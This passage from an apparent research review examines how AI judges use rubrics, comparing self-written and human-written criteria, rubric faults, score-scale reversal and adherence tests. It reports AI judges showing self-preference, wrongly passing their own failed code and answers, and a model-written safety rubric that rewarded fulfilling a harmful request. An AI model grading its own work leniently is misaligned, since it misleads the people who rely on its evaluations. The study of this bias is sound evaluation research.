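| GPT-5.4, one score with a criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | about 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight with a criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |
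| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight scores | 79.2% | – | 1.2 |

Averaging eight scores from the cheap model gained more than twice as much as the added sentence did for the full model, and cost 1.2 times as much as one full-model score. The first three scores gave most of the benefit. Some of the benefit came from breaking ties, so averaging would probably help less when a judge has to pick a winner. The criterion still added 2.1 points to the gain from averaging, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors.

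Thinking is another alternative. On difficult chat, Qwen3-4B gained 18.7 points with thinking and used 1.9 times as much computation as without it. The ready-made rubric added 8.8 points and took 1.3 times as much computation. A self-written rubric would take more because the judge has to write it first.

An extra call for every request therefore seems hard to justify if the judge is already accurate or is not yet using its reasoning mode. It is easier to justify when a request has several explicit requirements that a direct judge tends to overlook, or when repeated direct verdicts disagree. The effect varies so much between models that developers would need to test it on a few hundred labelled cases with their own judge.

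Writing a rubric adds much less to the cost when many responses share one task. For 1,000 answers to the same exam question, it adds one call to the 1,000 needed for marking. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) recommends having an expensive model prepare the rubric once per exam and cheap models apply it. In its experiment, small judges gave much the same scores as expensive ones when they had the rubric. Without it, scores rose and the judges agreed less. These results are evidence that a rubric improves agreement, but they don't show that it improves accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer included in the rubric.

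## Experiments that change only who wrote the rubric

When a judge using its own rubric picks the wrong response, it may have written bad criteria or applied good ones badly. Comparing its results with direct judging doesn't show which happened. An experimenter can find out by changing only who wrote the rubric and keeping the judge, the cases and the scoring steps the same. The difference between the judge's accuracy with a human-written rubric and its accuracy with its own is called the rubric gap. If the judge is more accurate with the human-written rubric, it could apply good criteria but failed to write them.

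### The RubricBench experiment

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to measure this gap. They took 1,147 response pairs from the existing collections HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. About 37% of the pairs concern general chat, 24% coding, 24% science and maths, 9% instruction following and 7% safety.

Most pairs in those collections were easy to judge, so the researchers kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

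- The request combined several requirements, which the user might have stated or only implied.
- The worse response looked better because it was longer, better formatted or more confident.
- The case involved reasoning errors that a correct final answer could hide.

Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics. For each request, two of them independently listed criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only criteria they agreed on. The final rubrics have 2 to 10 yes/no questions, usually 4 to 6. The team also tested some rubrics on other model responses to check that the criteria could separate good answers from bad ones. Three people therefore worked on each of these human-written rubrics, and some rubrics were also tested, while a self-written rubric is normally a first attempt.

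Seven judges chose between the responses under three conditions. With either kind of rubric, the judge assessed both responses on every criterion, justified its decision and named a winner.

| Judge | Direct | Self-written rubric | Gain over direct in points | Human-written rubric | Rubric gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 19.0 | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 6.5 | 73.4% | 26.7 |
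| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 3.1 | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 4.4 | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 1.6 | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 2.4 | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 3.1 | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Self-written rubrics raised accuracy by 1.6 to 19.0 points over direct judging, and human-written rubrics raised it by a further 22.1 to 28.3 points. Human-written rubrics also removed most of the differences between judges. With them, six of the seven judges scored between 82% and 86%, although their direct accuracy had ranged from 39% to 57%. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* reports a similar result for exams, where the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores once every judge had the rubric with the official answers.

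The gap also varied by subject. These are the results for Gemini-3-Flash.

| Subject | Self-written rubric | Human-written rubric | Rubric gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 |
| Science and maths | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 |
| Chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 |

The gap was smallest for instruction following, probably because those requests state most of the criteria. On safety, the judge did much worse with its own rubrics than it would have by guessing. In one case, a user asked for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric checked whether the response included all the details the user wanted. Safety accounts for only about 5 of the 27 points in the overall gap because it makes up so few of the pairs.

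Extra computation did not help much. When GPT-4o-mini drew 32 samples instead of 4 to write its rubrics, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Drawing more samples cannot add a requirement that the model leaves out every time. Having the judges revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

By contrast, even a few human criteria helped a lot. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request and 85.3% with up to eight. Excessive length doesn't seem to explain why its own rubrics did worse. They came from a method that typically writes about 15 criteria, but with RocketEval, which typically writes four or five, the same judge reached only 56.6%.

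### What the models left out

Zhang and colleagues had another model compare each model-written criterion with the human ones to see how the lists differed. Two criteria counted as a match only if essentially the same responses would satisfy both. Across five methods of writing rubrics, the models' lists contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. CheckEval, the method with the highest share, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen.

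Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call these criteria "hallucinated," which is too strong. If a human rubric has 5 criteria and a model writes 15 distinct ones, at least 10 of the 15 (67%) will be unmatched, even if the model has found all 5 human criteria.

A separate rating in the same paper also suggests that many unmatched criteria were sensible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored criteria from 1 to 5 for how necessary they were to the request. It gave the lowest score, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. Missing important requirements therefore seems to be a bigger weakness of the models than inventing unnecessary ones.

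The matching is uncertain too. Human experts agreed with the matching model on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria. If both rejected about 70% of the criteria, they would agree on 58% by chance, and kappa would be only 0.50.

A missing criterion can decide a case by itself. One user asked for generic Java code that would convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handle all the cases". The annotators considered this unrealistic. Their rubric had three requirements:

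- The response admits that covering every case is not realistic.
- It defines which queries it supports and which it excludes.
- Its code implements that limited set.

The model's rubric treated "all the cases" as a requirement. It also required a particular parsing library and programming pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned.

Response A was a partial converter presented as complete. Response B explained that full conversion was not feasible and offered a limited version. On the human rubric, A fails because its claim is misleading, and B wins. On the model's rubric, A passes the implementation checks, while B fails the completeness check because it stated its limits. Because the mistake is in the rubric, the judge can read both responses correctly and still choose A.

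### Whether people do better with the same rubrics

The seven-judge experiment does not show whether the models' rubrics were bad or merely hard for a model to apply. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs, once with the human-written rubrics and once with Gemini's. Gemini judged the same pairs.

| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
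| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Performance dropped about 30 points when Gemini's rubric replaced the human one, regardless of who applied it, compared with 7 to 9 points when Gemini replaced a human judge. On these pairs, writing the criteria was a much bigger problem than applying them, although judges do sometimes misapply a correct rubric.

The experiment had no condition in which people judged without a rubric. If they would have scored about 90% unaided, the human rubric added little and Gemini's rubric made their judgements worse. If they would have scored 61%, Gemini's rubric did no harm and the human rubric supplied nearly all the useful information. The two cases have different implications for giving human reviewers a model-written checklist.

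### Other objections to the result

Two of the seven judges started below 50% because many of the pairs have a worse response that looks better. A judge that is usually fooled can improve just by becoming more random. If it tosses a coin on a share *p* of the pairs, then:

new accuracy = (1 − p) × old accuracy + p × 50%

Random guessing on about two-thirds of the pairs could fully explain GPT-4o-mini's rise from 40.2% to 46.7% with its own rubrics. It could explain at most 11 of DeepSeek's 19 points, since guessing cannot raise accuracy above 50%. The other five judges started above 50%, so guessing would have lowered their accuracy. Nor can guessing explain accuracies of 73% to 85% with human rubrics. The objection therefore weakens the two largest gains from self-written rubrics but does not affect the evidence for the rubric gap.

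Sun and colleagues partially replicated the original study on the same pairs. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 59.0% with self-written rubrics and 83.1% with human ones, a gap of 24.1 points compared with 28.3 in the original. The gain from self-written rubrics over direct judging was less stable. GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5 points from its own rubrics in the original study and lost 4.3 in the later one. This difference is mostly due to its direct accuracy, which was 40.2% in the original study and 56.1% in the later one.

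It is unclear why the direct results differ so much. Zhang and colleagues say their direct judges did not reason explicitly, but their appendix includes instructions for the judge to reason first, much like those of Sun and colleagues. This uncertainty does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of rubric, because the judges followed the same item-by-item procedure with both.

The gap of 22 to 28 points comes from pairs chosen to be hard, and it is probably smaller on everyday pairs. On the three broader benchmarks described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B was already so accurate that even perfect human rubrics could raise accuracy by at most 13 points over direct judging, or 21.5 points over self-written rubrics.

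A harder objection to answer is that the human rubrics and the human labels may share conventions. The labels came from existing preference collections, so different people probably wrote the rubrics, but both groups may have similar views on when a chatbot should refuse or ask a question instead of answering.

In one RubricBench case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. One response asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a figure. The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing information and avoid calculating from guesses, which almost guaranteed that the first response would win. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead. People preferred the response that asked for the rate, but some users would surely be happy with an estimate that states its assumption.

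If conventions like this account for much of the gap, human rubrics still help a developer who wants a judge to follow those conventions, but the gap would be weaker evidence that people understand quality better than models do. Comparing both kinds of rubric against an outcome that does not depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether code passes hidden tests, would help settle this.

### Rubrics from similar cases

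If models lack the conventions behind human rubrics, showing them examples should help. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Physicians wrote its rubrics and gave each criterion points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken advice.

A small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote new rubrics for 300 of the conversations. An even smaller model then scored one physician-written response to each conversation, once with the new rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

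| How the model wrote its rubrics | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| From the conversation alone | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| After training directly on physicians' rubrics | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| With physicians' rubrics for 20 random conversations | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| With physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations | 0.50 | 0.37 |
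| The same, without reasoning first | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The average with the physicians' own rubrics was 0.37. Retrieving rubrics from similar conversations worked best, ahead of two kinds of extra training. But with a correlation of 0.55, many responses would still change places in the ranking. The method also needs human-written rubrics on related subjects, so it reduces the human work but doesn't eliminate it.

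The negative average in the first row suggests that the model subtracted points for good behaviour, which is a simpler problem than poor medical judgement. In one example, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do about complications. Five criteria in the model's rubric have positive points, adding up to 17. The other five have negative points, adding up to −17, but they describe good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency. A response that met all ten would score 0, the same as a response that met none.

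If this mistake was common, misunderstanding the scoring format caused part of the low correlation. Random examples would correct some of that misunderstanding by showing how negative points work, which may be why they raised the average score from −0.04 to 0.40. But they raised the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.47, so the format was probably not the only problem.

The labour rubric was also vague. It included urgent transfer and a list of warning signs but left out much of the physicians' practical advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. The physicians' rubric is also flawed, because one criterion gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, while another deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

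In Dhole's results, the match rate also depends heavily on the similarity threshold used to define a match. At a threshold of 0.2, 56% of the criteria that the model wrote from the conversation alone had no match in the physicians' rubrics. At a threshold of 0.1, only 9% had no match.

### When a model expands a human rubric

Another way to reduce the work is to have people write short criteria and a model fill in the detail. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions without help from models. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, a second reviewed them and a third made the final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or roughly 28 per question.

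An AI judge and human experts then decided whether reports met the criteria. The study used macro F1 to measure their agreement. This metric scores the judge separately on "satisfied" and "not satisfied" verdicts and averages the two scores. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5 when the two verdicts are about equally common.

| Version of the criteria | Agreement between judge and experts |
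|---|---|
| Human-written, with brief examples | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Human-written, without the examples | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| Expanded by a model | 0.51 to 0.56 |

The brief examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a model add qualifiers and further examples lowered it by about 20 points, to little better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. This fits the RAND results described earlier, where having a model elaborate on a human rubric made judges much less accurate on one task.

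However, the paper does not report that the experts judged the reports again with the expanded criteria. If the comparison used their original verdicts, the judge may have applied the expanded criteria correctly and disagreed with the experts because those criteria set a different standard. Expanding the criteria would still be a bad idea for anyone who wants to keep the experts' standard, but the disagreement would come from the changes to the criteria rather than from the judge's inability to follow long ones.

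### Naming the faults

A developer can't tell from low agreement what to fix. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) present RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric faults. They developed it from 85 rubrics, some human-written and some model-written, and 255 expert annotations. Three experts first criticised rubrics in their own words, and GPT-5.2 suggested ways to group the criticisms. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics.

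| Fault | What it means |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" or "professional" have no definition or example |
| Ungrounded verification | The marker must check a fact without an answer, source or procedure |
| Non-atomic criterion | One item combines several requirements, with no rule for partial credit |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the request requires |
| Rigidity | The rubric is stricter or narrower than the request |
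| Redundancy | Two or more items score the same thing |
| Hackability | A response can score highly through length, keywords or other superficial features |
| Misalignment | The rubric tests the wrong goal or makes a false assumption |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Points for minor items can make up for failing the main task |

The first three faults mainly threaten reliability, because markers will interpret the same item differently. The other six threaten validity. The model's SQL rubric has three of these six faults: it was written as if the task were possible, required a library nobody had asked for, and had no item about feasibility.

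*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies a version of RIFT to medical benchmarks, also lists "low signal", where a rubric gives nearly the same score to responses of clearly different quality. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the rubric gap to low signal. They argue that models list general virtues such as clarity and completeness, which good and bad responses often share, while people identify the specific point on which a response is likely to fail. The RubricBench annotators did this without seeing the responses, so a writer can produce criteria that separate good responses from bad ones without seeing them. Sun and colleagues' method, which learns reusable criteria from human preferences, nearly closes the gap.

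Models may also have trouble finding the faults. Aich and colleagues introduced one kind of fault at a time into 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound, and it missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. A model that finds faults in sound rubrics will probably make unnecessary changes when it revises its own, which may help explain why revision achieved so little in RubricBench.

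A simple statistical classifier identified the fault 75.0% of the time. The comparison with Opus favours the classifier, because it used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original, whereas Opus saw only one version. A developer with a new rubric has no perfect original to compare it with.

### Faults in human rubrics

Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics had their weights backwards, giving more points to criteria that an "expert panel" of five personas played by GPT-5.5 considered less essential. This shows that a model disagreed with the experts' priorities, but not which of them was right. Some of the ten may also be due to chance, since the experts' weights correlated only weakly with the panel's opinion (an average rank correlation of about 0.2).

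Automated rubrics sometimes beat human ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for research questions, and those from an automated method had a significantly higher win rate than human-written ones. They also beat rubrics that a model had written from its own knowledge. The comparison was meant to test how comprehensive and useful the rubrics were. The result is a reason not to treat every human-written rubric as the best possible one, although a more comprehensive rubric does not necessarily make a judge more accurate, as the 15-item checklists in RubricBench show.

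## Tests of whether the score follows the rubric

Human markers sometimes decide on a mark first and then find support for it in the rubric. An AI judge could do the same with its own rubric, and its completed checklist would then not show how it reached the verdict. Reading the checklist is not enough to tell whether this happened, because the output of AI judges often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

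Two kinds of evidence are more useful. If the rubric decides the score, changing a criterion should change the verdicts that depend on it, in the direction the change implies, and the judge's scores on the separate criteria should account for its overall verdict. When a formula adds up the criterion scores, they account for the total automatically, even if the judge paid little attention to the wording of each criterion.

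The direction of a change matters because almost any new instruction moves scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models check 600 question-answer pairs. More detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but design choices like this rarely affected accuracy. A longer rubric may therefore make a judge stricter with every answer.

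Asgari and colleagues compare two versions of a rubric by looking only at the outputs whose verdict changed. If a new criterion corrected 12 verdicts and spoiled 2, for example, random changes would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.3% of the time. A criterion that corrected 7 and spoiled 7 would have changed just as many verdicts with no overall improvement.

### Do the criterion scores explain the verdict?

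Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well a judge's criterion scores predict its overall verdict, which they call schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. The judge compared each response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

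overall verdict = constant + (weight 1 × correctness) + … + (weight 5 × style) + unexplained remainder

Schematic adherence is the equation's R², the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain. The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case judges combine criteria in a more complicated way. This raised R² by less than 0.04, and the table includes the increase.

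| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

A low adherence value shows that no single set of weights reproduces the judge's verdicts across all the requests. The judge may still have used its criteria, because the instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of request. For example, a judge that decides half the requests entirely by correctness and the other half entirely by style has an adherence of only 0.50 if the two scores are unrelated.

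Shifting weights are a less plausible explanation for low adherence when the criteria are strongly correlated. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If correctness and style correlated at 0.93 on individual responses, the imaginary judge would have an adherence of about 0.97, so shifting weights could hardly explain a value of 0.10.

Missing verdicts could also have lowered adherence, because the software recorded a tie when it could not find a verdict in the judge's reply. If it lost 30% of verdicts at random, a judge that otherwise followed its criteria perfectly would have an adherence of about 0.70, assuming wins and losses balance. It would have to lose a very large share of verdicts to bring the figure down to 0.10. The worst judges probably did decide partly on other grounds, or partly at random, but the exact figures don't measure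 how much.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) nevertheless treats the unexplained variation as bias and adds random noise to the scores to limit its influence. This seems too strong, since the unexplained variation can also include sensible differences in weighting.

A high adherence value is also ambiguous. A judge might like a response overall and then give it good marks on every criterion, which is the halo effect again. Its adherence would be close to 1 even though the criteria had no effect on its overall judgment. The halo effect could partly explain GPT-4o-mini's 0.74.

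Adherence also rises when many verdicts are combined into one rating. After the researchers converted the verdicts into a leaderboard, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation between models. They argue, correctly, that the conversion hides uncertainty, but some of the improvement is expected because errors on single responses cancel out. The leaderboard figure is weak evidence of whether any particular verdict followed the rubric.

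Regression cannot show whether the criterion scores determine the verdict or the reverse. To find out, an experimenter has to change the rubric and observe the effect.

### Renumbering the levels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, changed only the numbers. In their November 2026 test, a rubric in which 5 meant "excellent" became one in which 1 meant "excellent", with the criteria and descriptions left alone. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a different number for the same judgement. On a five-point scale, the researchers convert the new score back with:

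converted score = 6 − reversed score

A response that got 4 on the normal scale should get 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. Judges don't always repeat their own scores, however, so the researchers also ran the normal rubric twice and calculated:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and a converted reversed run

The table shows six of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries.

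| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed agree | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Reversing the scale accounts for far more of Gemma's inconsistency than GPT-5.4's, although the two models' normal and reversed scores agree equally well. This is because Gemma almost always gives the same score again when nothing changes.

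Across five benchmarks and seven judges, the deficit was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations and exceeded two points, the researchers' allowance for ordinary inconsistency, in 30. The larger of the two Qwen models had the larger deficit on four of the five benchmarks.

These results show that the numbers influence the score, but the descriptions influence it more. A judge that ignored the descriptions and kept giving the same number would agree with its converted score only when it gave a 3. Agreement between 65% and 82% is much too high for such a judge, unless it gave most summaries a 3. The measure counts all mismatches equally, whether the score moves by one point or across the whole scale.

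Any awkwardness in using the reversed scale explains little of GPT-4o-mini's deficit. In a smaller test, the model matched its own scores 90.2% of the time on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed one. Using the average of these two rates as the baseline lowers its deficit only from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when checking whether a summary was consistent with its source, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge keeps to a criterion better when it can check the response against something external. But GPT-5.4 had its largest deficit on consistency, and safety was among the worst criteria on another benchmark even though its descriptions were fairly explicit.

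Averaging a normal score with a reversed score, after converting the reversed score to the normal scale, brought judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. Accuracy on pairs with known answers rose in 17 of 21 cases, probably in part because averages produce fewer ties than whole numbers.

A judge that writes its own graded rubric will presumably put the best level at the top, so it won't have this exact problem. The finding is still relevant because the judge may give a 4 to the kinds of answers it usually would, regardless of how it has just described a 4. The experiment did not cover yes/no criteria, which have no numbered levels.

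### Predicting verdicts from the rubric, and reversing it

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) that a text classifier could predict a judge's verdicts without seeing the responses. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, decide whether responses met the physician-written criteria in HealthBench, then trained the classifier to predict each pass or fail from the wording of the criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance even after they allowed for one verdict being more common than the other, scoring above 0.5 on the usual measures and above 0.8 on some. They found a similar pattern with the criteria from ResearchRubrics.

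Being able to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria does not necessarily mean that the judge neglected the responses, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers to a health question will advise seeing a doctor, but far fewer will give the right starting dose of a particular drug. HealthBench's negative criteria describe harmful advice, which most responses avoid. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would therefore be predictable from the wording. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would give a fair baseline, and only predictability above that baseline would be a concern.

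Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further tests, in which they kept everything fixed except one element.

| What the researchers reversed | Share of verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| The response (one written to meet the criterion, one to violate it) | 37.7% |
| The criterion, for responses by Gemma | 16.8% |
| The criterion, for responses by Llama | 32.2% |

Differences in difficulty cannot explain these results, because each comparison involves the same case. The judge was also not guessing, at least on the reversed criteria. If it had chosen each verdict by tossing a fair coin, the verdict would have changed half the time, but it changed less often than that.

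However, a verdict should not always flip when a criterion is reversed. If "recommends ibuprofen" becomes "advises against ibuprofen", a response that never mentions ibuprofen fails both. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses, and the researchers' manual check may have missed some that were not true opposites. This is less of a problem for the test with reversed responses, but that test depends on Mistral having written responses that met or violated the criterion as intended.

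Stronger judges respond to a change of rubric. In RubricBench, all seven judges became far more accurate when a human-written rubric replaced their own, which could not happen if they ignored the rubric. That the small judge did not respond is therefore poor evidence of what a current model would do.

A rubric taken from an unrelated case would be another useful control. If a judge scored answers to a tax question just as accurately with criteria for a cake recipe as with its own rubric, the benefit would come from working through any list of criteria, whatever it contained.

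### Misapplying a correct rubric

Even with the human-written rubrics, RubricBench judges stayed at or below about 85% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to cases where people could reasonably disagree and partly to errors in applying the rubric, which they sort into four kinds:

- The judge treats a requirement as optional.
- It changes the priority of the criteria.
- It introduces a criterion of its own to break a tie.
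- It fails to reject a response when the task calls for rejection.

In the clearest case, the judge treated a requirement as optional. The user asked about code that places planets at random in three-dimensional space and has to keep them far enough apart. The human-written rubric required a complete replacement for one function, `generateRandomPlanets`, that the user could paste straight in. Response A contained the whole function, while Response B contained only a patch that checks whether two planets are too close, plus a separate suggestion to use a grid. The judge correctly noted that B failed the requirement but still chose it because it found B's diagnosis and explanation better.

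The judge scored the criterion correctly, but its overall verdict did not follow from that score. A program that rejected any response failing an essential item would have chosen A. But such a rule made Claude Sonnet 5.5 reject most of the faithful answers when Asgari and colleagues gave it ten checks.

Some of the other cases look more like gaps in the rubric. In one, the response had to be a screenplay and name a real NFL quarterback. Both responses failed on the quarterback, and the judge chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues count this as changing the priorities, but a requirement that both responses fail cannot separate them, and counting the other criteria met seems a reasonable way to decide. In another case, about drinking enough water, both responses met every criterion, so the judge had to pick a winner on some other basis.

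Judges can also misapply a single criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from judges checking the work of AI agents. One criterion required an agent to combine similar software tests into a single test with varying inputs. GPT-5.4 saw that the agent had done this for some tests, overlooked the repetitive ones that remained, and passed the work. Claude Opus 4.7 was too strict in another case. It failed an answer that described the right filter for matches with public code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

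A judge's verdict on one criterion can also shift depending on which other criteria it considers in the same call, even though the response stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. When a judge writes its own rubric, an unnecessary criterion can therefore do harm by changing the other verdicts, even if it carries no weight itself.

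A judge can also cite the relevant fact correctly without that fact determining the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive legal citation. The marking rules gave 0 or 1 for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but did not cover this omission. Three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, while three AI judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three AI judges named the missing section of the law in their explanations, but a reader could not tell from those explanations why the answer deserved about 6 points rather than 1.

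### Judges that favour their own answers

Judges tend to prefer responses by the same model or its relatives, which is called self-preference. Objective criteria might be expected to prevent this, since there is little room for taste in whether a text contains a comma. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on responses that the same 12 models had written. For each judge they calculated:

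self-preference ratio = share of failed criteria it wrongly passes in its own responses ÷ the same share in responses by unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a program can check every criterion. On LiveCodeBench, the criteria are hidden software tests, and the judge has to say whether the code would pass them. The table shows the largest judge from each model family, plus GPT-5.

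| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On LiveCodeBench, 8 of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient towards their own failures than towards other models' failures. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming because 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures also has a ratio of 20. On IFEval, all but one judge had a ratio above 1, but the difference was significant for only two.

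A model may score its own work too highly even without favouritism. If it misreads a coding problem, it will write the wrong program, and may then approve it because it misreads the problem again. Hiding who wrote the program would not prevent this error.

On HealthBench, six judges significantly favoured their own responses and four graded theirs significantly more harshly. The benchmark has no known answers, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five judges. By that standard, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, and the largest distortion for any model was about 10 points. Negative criteria were more prone to distortion than positive ones, and criteria on communication or emergency referrals were more prone to it than those on accuracy.

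On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two responses than when they checked a response against each criterion. It was about as strong when judges checked each criterion as when they gave a single estimate of the share of criteria a response met. Both of these methods used the same rubric, so the lower self-preference than in pairwise judging may come from looking at one response at a time rather than from checking each criterion separately.

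In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges showed this preference. It appeared both with a five-part rubric and without one. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the preference by 0.09 positions.

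The rubric in that study was a weak safeguard because it named broad qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores. The other judges' average is also not a medical standard. A model that favors answers that cover side effects will write such answers and rank them highly, and that preference may be correct.

These studies used fixed criteria, so they measured bias only in how judges apply a rubric. A self-written rubric can also introduce bias through its criteria, even if the judge writes it from the request alone, because a model asked what a good answer should contain will probably list what it would have written itself. To check for this, a researcher could have a different model apply the rubric. If the rubric writer's answers still gained an advantage, the bias would be in the criteria.

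### Criteria written before or after seeing the responses

Rubrics written after seeing the responses risk contamination, while those written from the prompt alone may miss the point on which the responses differ. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems in an early comparison, which first circulated in 2024 and uses models from that time. Five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five models wrote criteria for requests such as advice on weight loss or a hint for an algebra problem. They wrote one set from the request alone, then read three AI-generated answers and revised or added to it.

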